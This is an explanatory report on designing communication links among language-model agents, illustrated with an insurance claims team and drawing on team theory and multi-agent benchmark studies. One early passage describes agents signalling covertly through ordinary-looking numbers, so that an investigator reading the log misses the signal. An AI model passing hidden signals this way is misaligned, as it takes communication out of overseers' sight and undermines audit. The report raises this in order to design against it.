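In the booking example, neither agent's choice changed what the other saw. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much changes when it does. The problem that Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, analyze looks almost as simple as the booking example. A quantity X₀ starts at a random value with standard deviation σ. An upstream controller sees X₀ exactly and shifts it by U₁, which produces X₁ = X₀ + U₁. A downstream controller sees only X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and subtracts U₂. The expected loss is

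k²E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²].

Moving the quantity upstream is expensive or cheap depending on *k*, moving it downstream is free, and the aim is to end near zero.

Nonlinear rules can do much better than linear ones here, even though everything in the problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian. In the classic case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best linear rules have an expected loss of 0.96. The loss falls to about 0.40 if the upstream controller moves the quantity to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer. The downstream controller can then nearly always tell which value it was and cancel it, because its noise is small compared with the distance between the two. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reduced the expected loss to about 0.17.

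The upstream controller's action changes the quantity and also signals its new value to the downstream controller. Something similar could happen in the claims team. An estimator with no way to report doubt might write $5,000 when it is guessing and $4,983 when it has invoices. If the deciding agent learns the pattern, the team may decide better, but an investigator reading the log would see only two ordinary numbers. Even agents that fully share the team's aim can have a reason to signal through their outputs when the official links carry too little information.

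Lu and Li found exactly when linear rules are best. They always are if the standard deviation of X₀ is at most half that of the noise. Above that, they are best only if *k* reaches a threshold that rises toward 2 as σ grows. Otherwise, every optimal upstream rule is nonlinear and falls outside a broad family of well-behaved functions that mathematicians call tame, which includes every function definable by polynomial equations and inequalities. Simple rules may still come very close to the optimum. A designer might therefore look for hidden signals where an agent can adjust its output with little penalty and knows much more than the next agent can see.

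The remedy is to give the downstream agent what the upstream agent saw. Ho and Chu call an information structure partially nested if, whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows everything the first knew. A dynamic problem with this property reduces to a static one, and linear rules are again optimal in the Gaussian, quadratic case. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that full sharing of this kind reduces the loss in Witsenhausen's problem to zero. The value of the missing link is therefore the loss the agents incur without it. A designer who considered only linear rules would put that value at 0.96, but the link is worth at most about 0.17 to a team that already uses the best rules found so far.

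In practice, partial nesting means sending the evidence along with the conclusion. If the fraud checker's score can change the decision, the deciding agent should also receive the earlier claims that produced the score.

The calculation is harder for longer chains. Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a series of controllers, in which each one in the middle has to interpret the signal it receives and create a new one with a single action. With three controllers, and linear rules for those that signal, they found three separate solutions that small adjustments could not improve. As the spread of the starting value changed, the best of the three switched abruptly at two points. Gradual tuning could easily settle on the wrong solution, or stay with one that is no longer the best.

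### Why nobody can compute the best rules in general

Even static problems are hard without Radner's conditions. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general static team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The calculation gets even harder when decisions span several steps, because a rule has to specify an action for every possible history. Suppose each of two agents sees one of two signals at each of five steps, and each time picks one of two actions. There are 62 possible histories of signals, so each agent has 2⁶² possible rules, or about 4.6 quintillion, and the designer has to find the best pair. As Park and colleagues note in *TeamGym*, Bernstein and colleagues established in 2002 that the exact problem can be intractable even with a fixed number of steps. The count alone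 doesn't prove this, because a clever method might skip nearly all the pairs.

The hardness results concern solving every problem of a given kind exactly. A particular team may have an easy problem, and a good approximation is often enough. But the results do mean that a designer shouldn't expect a general tool that can find the best set of links for any agent team.

### Language models don't follow optimal rules

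Classical team theory assumes that somebody can work out the agents' best joint rules in advance. Under those rules, an additional link between agents can never make decisions worse, because the receiver could always ignore it. This guarantee doesn't hold for language-model agents, which follow instructions and trained habits instead and don't reliably ignore what they should.

Park and colleagues showed this with 44 tax problems and three models. In one arrangement, a single agent held all but one of the necessary facts, and some agents held none of them but had other source material to read. The deciding model succeeded in 21.2% of cases when it received everyone's messages, and in 68.9% when the researchers deleted only the messages from agents without necessary facts. Such agents' messages did no measurable harm when the agents had no source material, so the damage came from what they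 wrote after reading irrelevant documents. The experiment doesn't show whether those messages misled the deciding model or just made the transcript too long. Park and colleagues separately measured the loss that occurs when designers spread facts across a team.

Extra links can also be redundant. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) added a tool that let every agent message any other. Teams built on the two stronger models scored about the same as before, while teams built on the weakest model lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points under one style of instructions. Most messages were reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's result. In the booking example, these links would be close to the bottom row of the correlation table.

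These results count against at least the simplest form of the advice to send all the evidence with every conclusion. A deciding agent may do better with the relevant pages and a way to request the rest than with the whole file.

### A working procedure

The formulas show an insurer what to compare when valuing a link between two language models, but they won't give the value itself. The insurer can make these comparisons by experiment, provided the agents broadly share its objective.

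1. For each pair of agents, write down what the sender sees that the receiver doesn't, and which of the receiver's choices it could change. If there is nothing to write, leave the link out. Look for facts that matter only in combination, such as the invoice date and the date of the leak.

2. Set a price for each remaining link, including the cost of investigating it later. Prices can depend on one another. If the fraud checker already sends a draft to the estimator, sending the same draft to the policy checker adds no new turn to the influence set of the final decision.

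3. Collect past claims for which the right answer is known. Run the team on them with no links among the specialists, then give a single agent all the relevant information. With optimal rules the difference would be an upper limit on what any set of links could gain. With language models it is only a rough guide, but if it is close to zero, more links are probably not the answer.

4. Add links greedily, and test likely pairs together. Revise the sender's and the receiver's instructions for each test. Afterwards, try removing each link in turn, including any that were there at the start.

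5. Test the chosen structure again on fresh claims, because the winner among many candidates usually owes something to luck. Small samples won't do. If a link corrects 3% of decisions and spoils 1%, the designer needs about 780 claims, each run with and without the link, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

6. Find every place where an agent acts on a result without seeing the evidence behind it. Either supply the evidence or give the sender an explicit field for its doubts, so that it has less reason to express them through the result itself.

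7. Repeat the tests after changing a model. A stronger deciding agent may make good use of a link that confused its predecessor, or may no longer need it.

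## Choosing the shape of the network

A designer who tests links one at a time still needs a structure to start from. Two economic models explain why so many human organizations have a center and why most of their work never reaches it. Experiments with language models since 2025 support parts of both explanations, but they also suggest that a single agent works best for many tasks.

### The time it takes to read a message

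Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, start from the fact that people need time to absorb what others tell them. A clerk who reads only invoices gets faster at it, so specialization saves time. But the specialists have to report to someone, and reading the reports takes time too. Working together is worthwhile when specialization saves more time than reading the reports takes.

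In this model, the most efficient networks are centralized. People hand work to subordinates only when they themselves are overloaded, and the number of steps to the top tends to become similar across the organization. An earlier version, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), describes organizational design as deciding who may communicate with whom, and presents restricting access as an important way to reduce communication.

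A hub requires far less total reading than a full peer-to-peer structure, but one agent does all of it. In a hypothetical team of 50 agents with 1,000-word reports, a hub's coordinating agent reads 49 reports per round. In a full peer-to-peer structure, every agent reads 49, which makes 2,450 readings. The hub's coordinating agent has to read 49,000 words, which may be more than it can use well.

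At that point, delegation is the better choice under the model. Seven intermediate coordinators could each summarize seven reports, leaving the deciding agent with seven summaries to read. That agent would then be a step further from the evidence, and any summary could omit a fact the decision depends on.

The model applies only imperfectly to language models, because an agent doesn't get faster at invoices by reading more of them. Specialization has to help in other ways, such as by giving the agent a shorter context, its own tool or a specially trained model. If one agent can read the whole claim file well, these gains may be small, and the same reasoning favors using a single agent.

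### Passing only the hard cases upward

A hub sends every case through the center. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) explains why many organizations don't work this way. Nobody can know how to solve every problem, and it takes effort to find the person who can solve a particular one. In Garicano's model, production workers therefore learn to solve the common or easy problems, and specialists handle the exceptional or harder ones.

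Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and a claims officer needs ten minutes for each. Handling them all would take 167 hours, or about 21 officers. If an agent settles 90% of the claims, the rest take about 17 hours, or two officers. Raising the agent's share to 95% halves the officers' remaining work. The insurer should keep extending the agent to new kinds of claims until the next kind is so rare that covering it would cost more than referring those claims to officers. In software, much of that cost comes from maintaining and testing another rule.

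The resulting structure is a chain that most cases leave early. It suits accountability because routine claims involve few agent turns and difficult ones reach a named person.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that a young empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That evidence comes from human organizations. The theory requires workers to notice when a problem is too hard for them, and language models may not do this. A plumber who can't repair a boiler usually knows it, but a language model may give a confident wrong answer instead of passing the claim to the officer.

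An insurer needs to measure both how many claims the agent settles and how many of the hard ones it refers. Referral rules that ordinary code can check, such as referring any claim with a missing document or two conflicting dates, don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own ability.

### A comparison of 260 configurations

Neither model quantifies how much a structure gains or loses with actual language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by running a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They used nine language models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, giving 260 configurations in total. All had the same tools and task instructions, and a matched computing budget that averaged 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per attempt.

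The standard teams had three working agents. In the no-communication teams, the system joined the three answers without comparing them. The hub teams added a coordinating agent that could check the others' work, and the peer-to-peer teams debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct links. This table gives the results for five of the benchmarks, with each team's change relative to the single agent.

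| Task | Single agent's success rate | No communication | Hub | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The +80.8% is a relative increase, from a success rate of 34.9% to 63.1%. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. The hub did 19.2% worse than the single agent, and the no-communication team did 1.7% better. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, so using a team did not by itself improve results on average.

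The financial tasks split naturally. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not split. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The coordinator assigned the lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

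An insurance claim involves both parallel and sequential work. Different agents can read the policy, the invoices and the customer's earlier claims at the same time. Calculating the payment is sequential because the insurer must establish what the policy covers before applying the limits and the deductible. One agent, or ordinary code, should probably do the whole calculation.

The matched budget makes the comparison fair, but limits it to whether a fixed amount of computing should be divided among several agents. An insurer willing to spend more on a team might get better results. Under the fixed budget, hub teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2, which left the teams less reasoning for each turn. Kim and colleagues warn that reasoning per agent becomes very thin beyond three or four agents, but the limit varies. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini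 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

The no-communication results should also be read with caution, because joining three answers is a poor way to use them. Voting on the answers or testing each one might have worked much better.

### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when a team will help, and found that adding agents makes performance worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, and the team still has to use part of its budget for messages.

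The statistical support for this rule is weaker than their summary suggests. One term in their equation measures whether extra agents help less when the single agent is better. It is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Single-agent success by itself remains significant after the correction, but that mainly shows that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

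Other evidence does support the rule. It was correct for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests, although each benchmark had only 20 tasks. There are exceptions in both directions. Peer-to-peer teams improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate in the office tasks, and hub teams did worse than a single agent's 34.4% at the command line. The rule is a reasonable guide and easy to apply, since the insurer only has to test a single agent first.

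The full equation predicts success rates from the model's capability, the task and the structure. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates across configurations not used to fit it. A version with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the other variables add little.

The equation does better at ranking structures. It identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that considers only capability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show that the equation would work for insurance claims.

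The main experiment used GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5, all of them now more than a year old. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web research tasks. The equation predicted that the hybrid structure would do best for all three, but each time a hub or a peer-to-peer team did better. The basic pattern still held, in that the model that did best alone gained least from a team. The two Gemini models succeeded on 36% and 34% of tasks alone and gained about 40% from the best team structure, while GPT-5.2 started at 45% and gained 6.7%.

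### Three measures of error

The most striking numbers in the study are easy to misread. Without communication, errors grow by a factor of 17.2, and with a hub by a factor of 4.4. These factors do not count wrong answers. Kim and colleagues use three different measures of error:

| Measure | What it compares with a single agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | Extra work that arises from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in execution records | 17.2 times without communication, 7.8 peer-to-peer, 5.1 hybrid, 4.4 with a hub |
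| Task-level amplification | The share of tasks that fail | About 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Factual error rate | The rate of factual mistakes, found by validators for each subject | 22.7% lower on average for the three structures with communication, 4.6% higher without communication |

The no-communication team failed 83.0% of the Minecraft tasks, 1.9 times the single agent's 43.2%. A factor of 17.2 could not describe failed tasks here, because 17.2 times 43.2% is far more than 100%. The measures can also give opposite results. By the trace-level measure, a hub is worse than a single agent, which scores 1.0, but teams with a hub made fewer factual mistakes.

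The researchers also applied the same trace-level values for each structure to every benchmark. Error amplification by itself does not significantly predict success once the equation includes the other measures of coordination. An insurer therefore can't use the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 to estimate how many wrong refusals a hub would prevent. The figures do suggest that an agent or program should check the specialists' work before it is combined.

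### Links spread right and wrong answers alike

By 2024, experiments with GPT and Mistral models had shown that the agents in a debate don't all need to receive one another's messages. Teams with fewer links did as well as or better than fully linked teams and used much less computing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted answers to investigate why, and report the results in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

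Six agents, all running GPT-3.5 but assigned different roles, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers took 500 questions that the team answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. They also took 500 questions that the team got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. They repeated both tests while varying the network between a chain and a fully linked structure.

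For a team of *N* agents, their measure of spread for one question is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ/√dᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if the planted answer in agent *i* flips the team's result and 0 if it doesn't, and dᵢ is the number of links that agent *i* has.

The chain reduced the spread of wrong answers by up to 19% compared with a fully connected network, which increased the spread of right answers by 10.5% over the chain. The real differences in flipped answers are probably larger, because dividing by √dᵢ gives less weight to agents with many links. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

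GPT-3.5 is very old, and a stronger model may be better at rejecting another agent's mistake, so the best number of links could be higher today. But the trade-off should remain as long as agents sometimes accept wrong messages.

Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. This advice is hard to apply to the claims team's document reader, which may misread dates but has facts that the other agents need. Checking its dates before the report goes out would be better than cutting its links.

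Automatic methods for choosing links have a mixed record. Shen and colleagues found that two of them, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, did no better than removing a moderate number of links at random. Their own method, EIB-Learner, designs a new structure for every question and was more accurate than the existing methods on six benchmarks. But a structure that changes with each claim makes decisions harder to account for, because an investigator would first have to establish which agents were linked for that claim, and the insurer could not test every structure in advance.

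A hub with one round keeps the specialists' reports independent of one another, but with several rounds the coordinator can pass one agent's mistake on to the rest. Kim and colleagues' hub ran for up to five rounds with three working agents, so as many as 15 reports could have affected the final answer. The three rounds of peer-to-peer debate produced nine. Both exceed the limit of eight earlier turns proposed for the claims team.

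### When agents become too much alike

A team of different models can find answers that any one of them would miss, but only if they don't copy one another. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this in *The Interaction Tax* with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization tasks, such as finding a short route through 50 cities. A program scored every answer, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

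They measured how much communication added to the score that the same models reached by working independently. These are the averages over eight of the tasks:

| Structure | Three copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain in which each agent revises the last answer | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
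| Independent answers, which one agent then combines | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading one another's full answers helped copies of one model slightly and hurt mixed teams. The average distance between the agents' answers fell from 0.315 to 0.229, and most of the damage happened within a single round. This is a mild case of unintended coordination by the definition used for the claims team, because the researchers asked the agents to improve their answers and the agents also became more alike.

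The comparison is harder for mixed teams, since picking the best of three different models' answers is already a strong method. It is still the right comparison for a designer who could use that method instead. On five of seven tasks, the agent that was supposed to combine the independent answers copied the best one at least 80% of the time. Ordinary code could do that from the scores and would leave a simpler record.

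Criticism helped when the fault was easy to find. In one task, the agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A critic could see that a selection was too heavy and suggest what to remove. In debates on this task, teams of different models produced valid answers in all ten runs, while teams of one model did so in two. Another task asked for a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced. Finding a violation meant searching through many combinations, and mixed teams produced no valid answers in ten runs, while teams of one model produced six.

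For the claims team, this suggests asking a reviewing agent, for example, whether the invoice items add up to the total rather than whether the claim seems consistent.

The experiment was small, with five runs per condition for most tasks. When one task is left out, the measured advantage of using different models falls from 0.188 points to 0.014 and could be zero. No team structure beat the best single-agent methods on average. Keeping agents apart until the end works best when there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Ann and colleagues had a scoring program for this, but Kim and colleagues' no-communication teams did not. An insurer can use a program to check arithmetic, but not to score whether a refusal was fair.

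Agents can also lose variety when they all run on one model. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3. Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set, so a set of ten identical proposals scores 1 and a set of ten completely different ones scores 10. Human experts who compared pairs of sets agreed with the score 87% of the time.

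Teams of agents playing early-career researchers of equal rank scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals, while teams playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals scored higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, although DeepSeek-V3 itself did the marking. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy. Expertise alone doesn't explain it, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents had equal rank.

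Larger teams added little. When the team grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3 distinct ideas.

Having every agent write down its ideas before reading anyone else's gave the most variety at the start, and splitting the team into subgroups made disagreement last longer. Neither remedy works for every model. Subgroups seemed to reduce variety with o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, and proposals from GPT-5.1 stayed similar under every arrangement the researchers tried.

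An insurer should want variety in its agents' output only at some stages of handling a claim. Chen and colleagues compared proposals from separate sessions on the same topic. For claims, the equivalent would be several decisions on identical facts, which should all be the same. Variety is useful earlier, for example when agents list innocent explanations for a suspicious invoice before one of them calls it fraud.

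### From the task to a structure

A fixed set of links may be a poor fit for tasks that require agents to act together at a particular moment. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested temporary links in two simulated environments. Its software used the agents' plans to predict which joint tasks would fail, then opened a channel among the agents involved so that they could revise their plans. More tasks succeeded, but the agents put more effort into messages and decisions. In an accountable system, the log would also have to record when each channel opened and why.

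The following table gives starting points for testing individual links. It has no row for shared boards, which Kim and colleagues left out of their comparison. The best structure also depends on which agents hold the necessary facts, so two tasks that look alike can need different links.

A task may fit several rows. Claims handling splits into parts, which favors a hub, and most claims are routine, which favors passing only the hard ones upward. The insurer can do both by letting one agent settle simple claims and sending the rest to a hub of specialists, with the claims officer above it.

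| Feature of the task | Structure to try first | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent can read everything and succeeds more than about 45% of the time | Single agent | Kim and colleagues: good as a rule of thumb, with exceptions | Nobody catches the agent's mistakes |
| Each step depends on the one before | Single agent, or a chain if the steps need separate tools or permissions | Kim and colleagues: every team structure lost 39% to 70% on Minecraft planning; they did not test a chain | In a chain, later agents build on an early mistake |
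| The parts can proceed separately and then need combining | Hub with one round | Kim and colleagues: +80.8% on financial analysis, with up to five rounds | The coordinator drops or misreads a fact |
| There are more reports than one coordinator can use well | Hub with intermediate coordinators | Bolton and Dewatripont: theory only | Summaries lose the evidence |
| Most cases are routine and a few are hard | Chain that passes only hard cases upward | Garicano: theory, with support from human firms | The first agent doesn't recognize a hard case |
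| Agents search a large space and one agent's find can redirect the others | Peer-to-peer with a moderate number of links | Kim and colleagues: +9.2% on web research with full links; Shen and colleagues: moderate linking was best, with an old model | A wrong answer spreads and looks like agreement |
| A program can reliably score the answers | No communication between different models, then pick the best answer | Ann and colleagues: small experiment | The score misses something that matters |
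| The aim is a wide range of ideas | Independent writing first, then subgroups | Chen and colleagues: large experiment on research proposals, but the effect varies by model | Agents agree too early |
| Agents must act at the same time or place | Temporary links when plans conflict | Yang and colleagues: two simulated environments | Agents spend too long coordinating |

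## Deciding what messages carry and who reads them

A link between agents helps only if the sender passes on something the receiver needs. People and language models often fail to do this, even when they share an objective and can talk freely. Designers can reduce this problem by setting rules for what agents report, when they speak, how long their messages can be and who reads them.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

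Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. Everyone knows all of B's strengths and the same one of A's, and each person also knows one more of A's strengths that the others don't. Each person sees three strengths for B and two for A, so B looks better to everyone. If they pooled what they knew, they would choose A.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) studied it with a simulated political caucus and proposed that two kinds of information tend to dominate a discussion: facts that everyone already has, and facts that support what members already prefer. Shared facts dominate partly because more people can mention them. In a group of three, if each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know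 comes up 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows.

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They discussed shared information more than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### The same failure in language models

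Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City and East Town offer good shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

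On three such tasks, agents running on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and only 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. Groups of four people improved from 12.5% to 38.5% after a 15-minute chat, although people with all the facts scored only 60.4%.

Across all 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with complete information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Stronger models didn't always do better in discussion. Versions of GPT-5 did only slightly better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. All of these models are more than a year old.

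Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% at 20. Larger groups gained less from talking: discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three and 0.6 points in groups of seven, though there were only seven tasks for the first size and five for the second. Several other changes did help GPT-4.1:

| Change to the discussion | Tasks | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
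|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agents that their facts differ | 3 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Instruct the agents to share everything | 3 | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Have another agent summarize each round | 18 | 3.7% | 24.1% |
| Exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 18 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Have software add all of an agent's facts to its first message | 18 | 3.7% | 92.6% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, as the last row shows, but they failed to bring them up. In the two-round arrangement, each agent gave one or two relevant facts per round and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

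The gains may be smaller elsewhere. The original instructions limited every message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that the agents had different facts. The 18 tasks also seem unusually hard for teams, since Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 17.3% on them but scored 55.0% on the full set.

Telling one agent to disagree with the others is less dependable. It raised GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

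### Finding the facts a decision depends on

The evacuation tasks give each agent a short list of facts, but a claims agent first has to find the facts in invoices and policy documents. TeamGym, the test environment by Park and colleagues, measures the difficulty of finding facts separately from the difficulty of using them, with problems built from contracts, regulations, company filings, medical records, research papers and program code.

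To do this, the researchers need to know exactly which facts each decision depends on. Let Ω(S) be all the problems of the same kind that are consistent with a set of facts *S*, and let D\*(q) be the best decisions for problem *q*. The set *S* is sufficient if at least one decision is best for every problem in Ω(S):

⋂ D\*(q) ≠ ∅, taken over all *q* in Ω(S).

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one fact would make it insufficient. In the burst-pipe claim, the dishwasher's purchase date and the date of the leak could form a minimal set.

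Nobody can list every possible problem, so the researchers approximate this test. They start with a correct decision and the reasoning behind it, and mark the passages that seem to support it. A model checks that the passages together support the decision, then removes them one at a time and checks whether the decision becomes uncertain. Passages whose removal causes no uncertainty are dropped, and the rest are the needed facts. For code repair, where many solutions can be correct, the researchers use a looser version.

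The method did fairly well when two human reviewers checked 20 sets. Both judged every set sufficient, and for 18 sets they also agreed that every fact was necessary.

The researchers then test each problem under three conditions. In the first, one agent receives all the needed facts and decides. In the second, the same facts are divided among a team. In the third, each team member receives source documents and has to find its facts in them. In a payroll tax problem, for example, an agent in the second condition reads that George received $5,012, while an agent in the third has to find that payment in a long excerpt.

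Park and colleagues also compared five communication structures:

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Deciding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | They speak in a fixed order and can read earlier messages | A separate agent that reads everything |
| Current-speaker selection | Each speaker chooses the next one | A separate agent that reads everything |
| Simultaneous responses | All report at once, without seeing one another's messages | A separate agent that reads everything |
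| Coordinator-selected speaker | A coordinator chooses one agent at a time and asks it a question | The coordinator |
| Broadcast query | A coordinator sends all of them the same question and they answer at once | The coordinator |

### What teams lose

Dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points across eight models and 12 collections of source material. Making the agents find their facts in documents lowered it by a further 19.9 points. In these tests, each agent had one needed fact, and a coordinator chose who spoke.

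The first figure covers everything that changes when a team replaces one agent, including malfunctions. In one problem, a coordinator sent 15 questions to agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and got 15 empty replies. In the legal tasks, leaving out runs that ended without a readable decision reduces the gap from 25.5 to 20.5 points.

The averages also give a small model such as Gemma 3 4B the same weight as GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested. Dividing the facts lowered GPT-5.5's score by less than seven points on seven of the 12 collections, but by 40.6 points on questions about program code and 52.8 on code repair. The researchers also tested a fourth condition, in which one agent read all the team's documents, on every collection except code repair. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on eight of the collections.

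| Type of problem | One agent, needed facts | Team, needed facts | One agent, all documents | Team, divided documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 96.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Civil rights lawsuits | 100% | 93.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Banking rules | 100% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Tax calculations | 93.3% | 91.1% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Medical records | 96.6% | 65.5% | 31.0% | 37.9% |
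| Biomedical papers | 93.3% | 88.9% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Company filings | 86.7% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Annual reports | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

For this model, finding the facts was usually harder than passing them on, and dividing the reading among agents didn't reliably help. The team's clearest advantage was on the company filings and annual reports, but the single agent produced no usable output on 30% of those problems. Each row has only 18 to 45 problems, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Even so, an insurer should test a single agent on the whole file before assuming that specialists will read it better.

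### Start with an open question

A coordinator can talk to every agent and still miss facts because of how it words its questions. Park and colleagues found this when they tested two Qwen3 models on 59 problems about company filings. When each agent held one needed fact, round robin had a success rate 17.8 points higher than a coordinator that questioned one agent at a time. When one agent held all the facts but one, the difference grew to 31.4 points, even though 99.2% of the agents with needed facts had spoken.

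In one problem, a coordinator had to find two figures from the 2023 annual report of Ball, a packaging company. The first agent held the number of employees, the staff turnover rate and the fact that packaging accounts for up to 40% of customers' emissions. The coordinator asked it only about employees and turnover, so the agent never mentioned the 40% figure. A second agent supplied a wrong figure of about 20%, and the coordinator's second answer was twice the correct value.

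To test the explanation, the researchers replayed the conversations with the same speakers in the same order but changed the questions. In some replays, they added a list of the topics covered by the agent's needed facts and asked for evidence on each topic.

| What the agent received | Success when each agent held one needed fact | Success when one agent held all but one |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's original question | 65.5% | 37.3% |
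| The original question and the list of topics | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| An invitation to contribute, with no specific question | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| The invitation and the list of topics | 74.3% | 70.9% |

A coordinator should therefore begin by asking each agent for everything relevant to the decision. Narrow questions are more useful afterwards. In another run of the Ball problem, with the facts spread among three agents, the coordinator asked for a shipment figure from an agent that didn't have it, then got it from another. Round robin failed on the same problem because the deciding agent received inconsistent employee numbers and couldn't ask about them.

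The claims team can do both within its limit of eight earlier turns. The four specialists' instructions can include the open question, so their first reports take only four turns, which leaves four for two follow-up questions and two answers.

The lists of topics are harder to copy. The researchers knew what information each agent had because they built the problems. An insurer would have to use past claims to draw up a general list for each specialist, and a list can draw attention away from topics it omits.

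### Leave room for the needed facts

Message length also matters, up to a point. With GPT-5.5 on 53 legal problems, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens (roughly 95 English words) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the civil rights lawsuits, where the average success rate rose from 37.9% to 79.3%. The facts needed in those cases averaged 69 tokens each, so many couldn't fit in 32 tokens. The contract problems barely improved, from 76.4% to 77.8%. They were multiple-choice and usually depended on only two facts, so a short hint may have been enough. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, didn't consistently benefit from longer messages on either kind of problem.

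Each agent in this test had one needed fact, so 128 tokens isn't a general recommendation. A document reader with six relevant facts needs more room. The insurer can set the limit by checking how often it cuts messages off. In the test, the 32-token limit cut off messages in about 93% of runs, the 128-token limit in 23%, and the 256-token limit in fewer than 1%.

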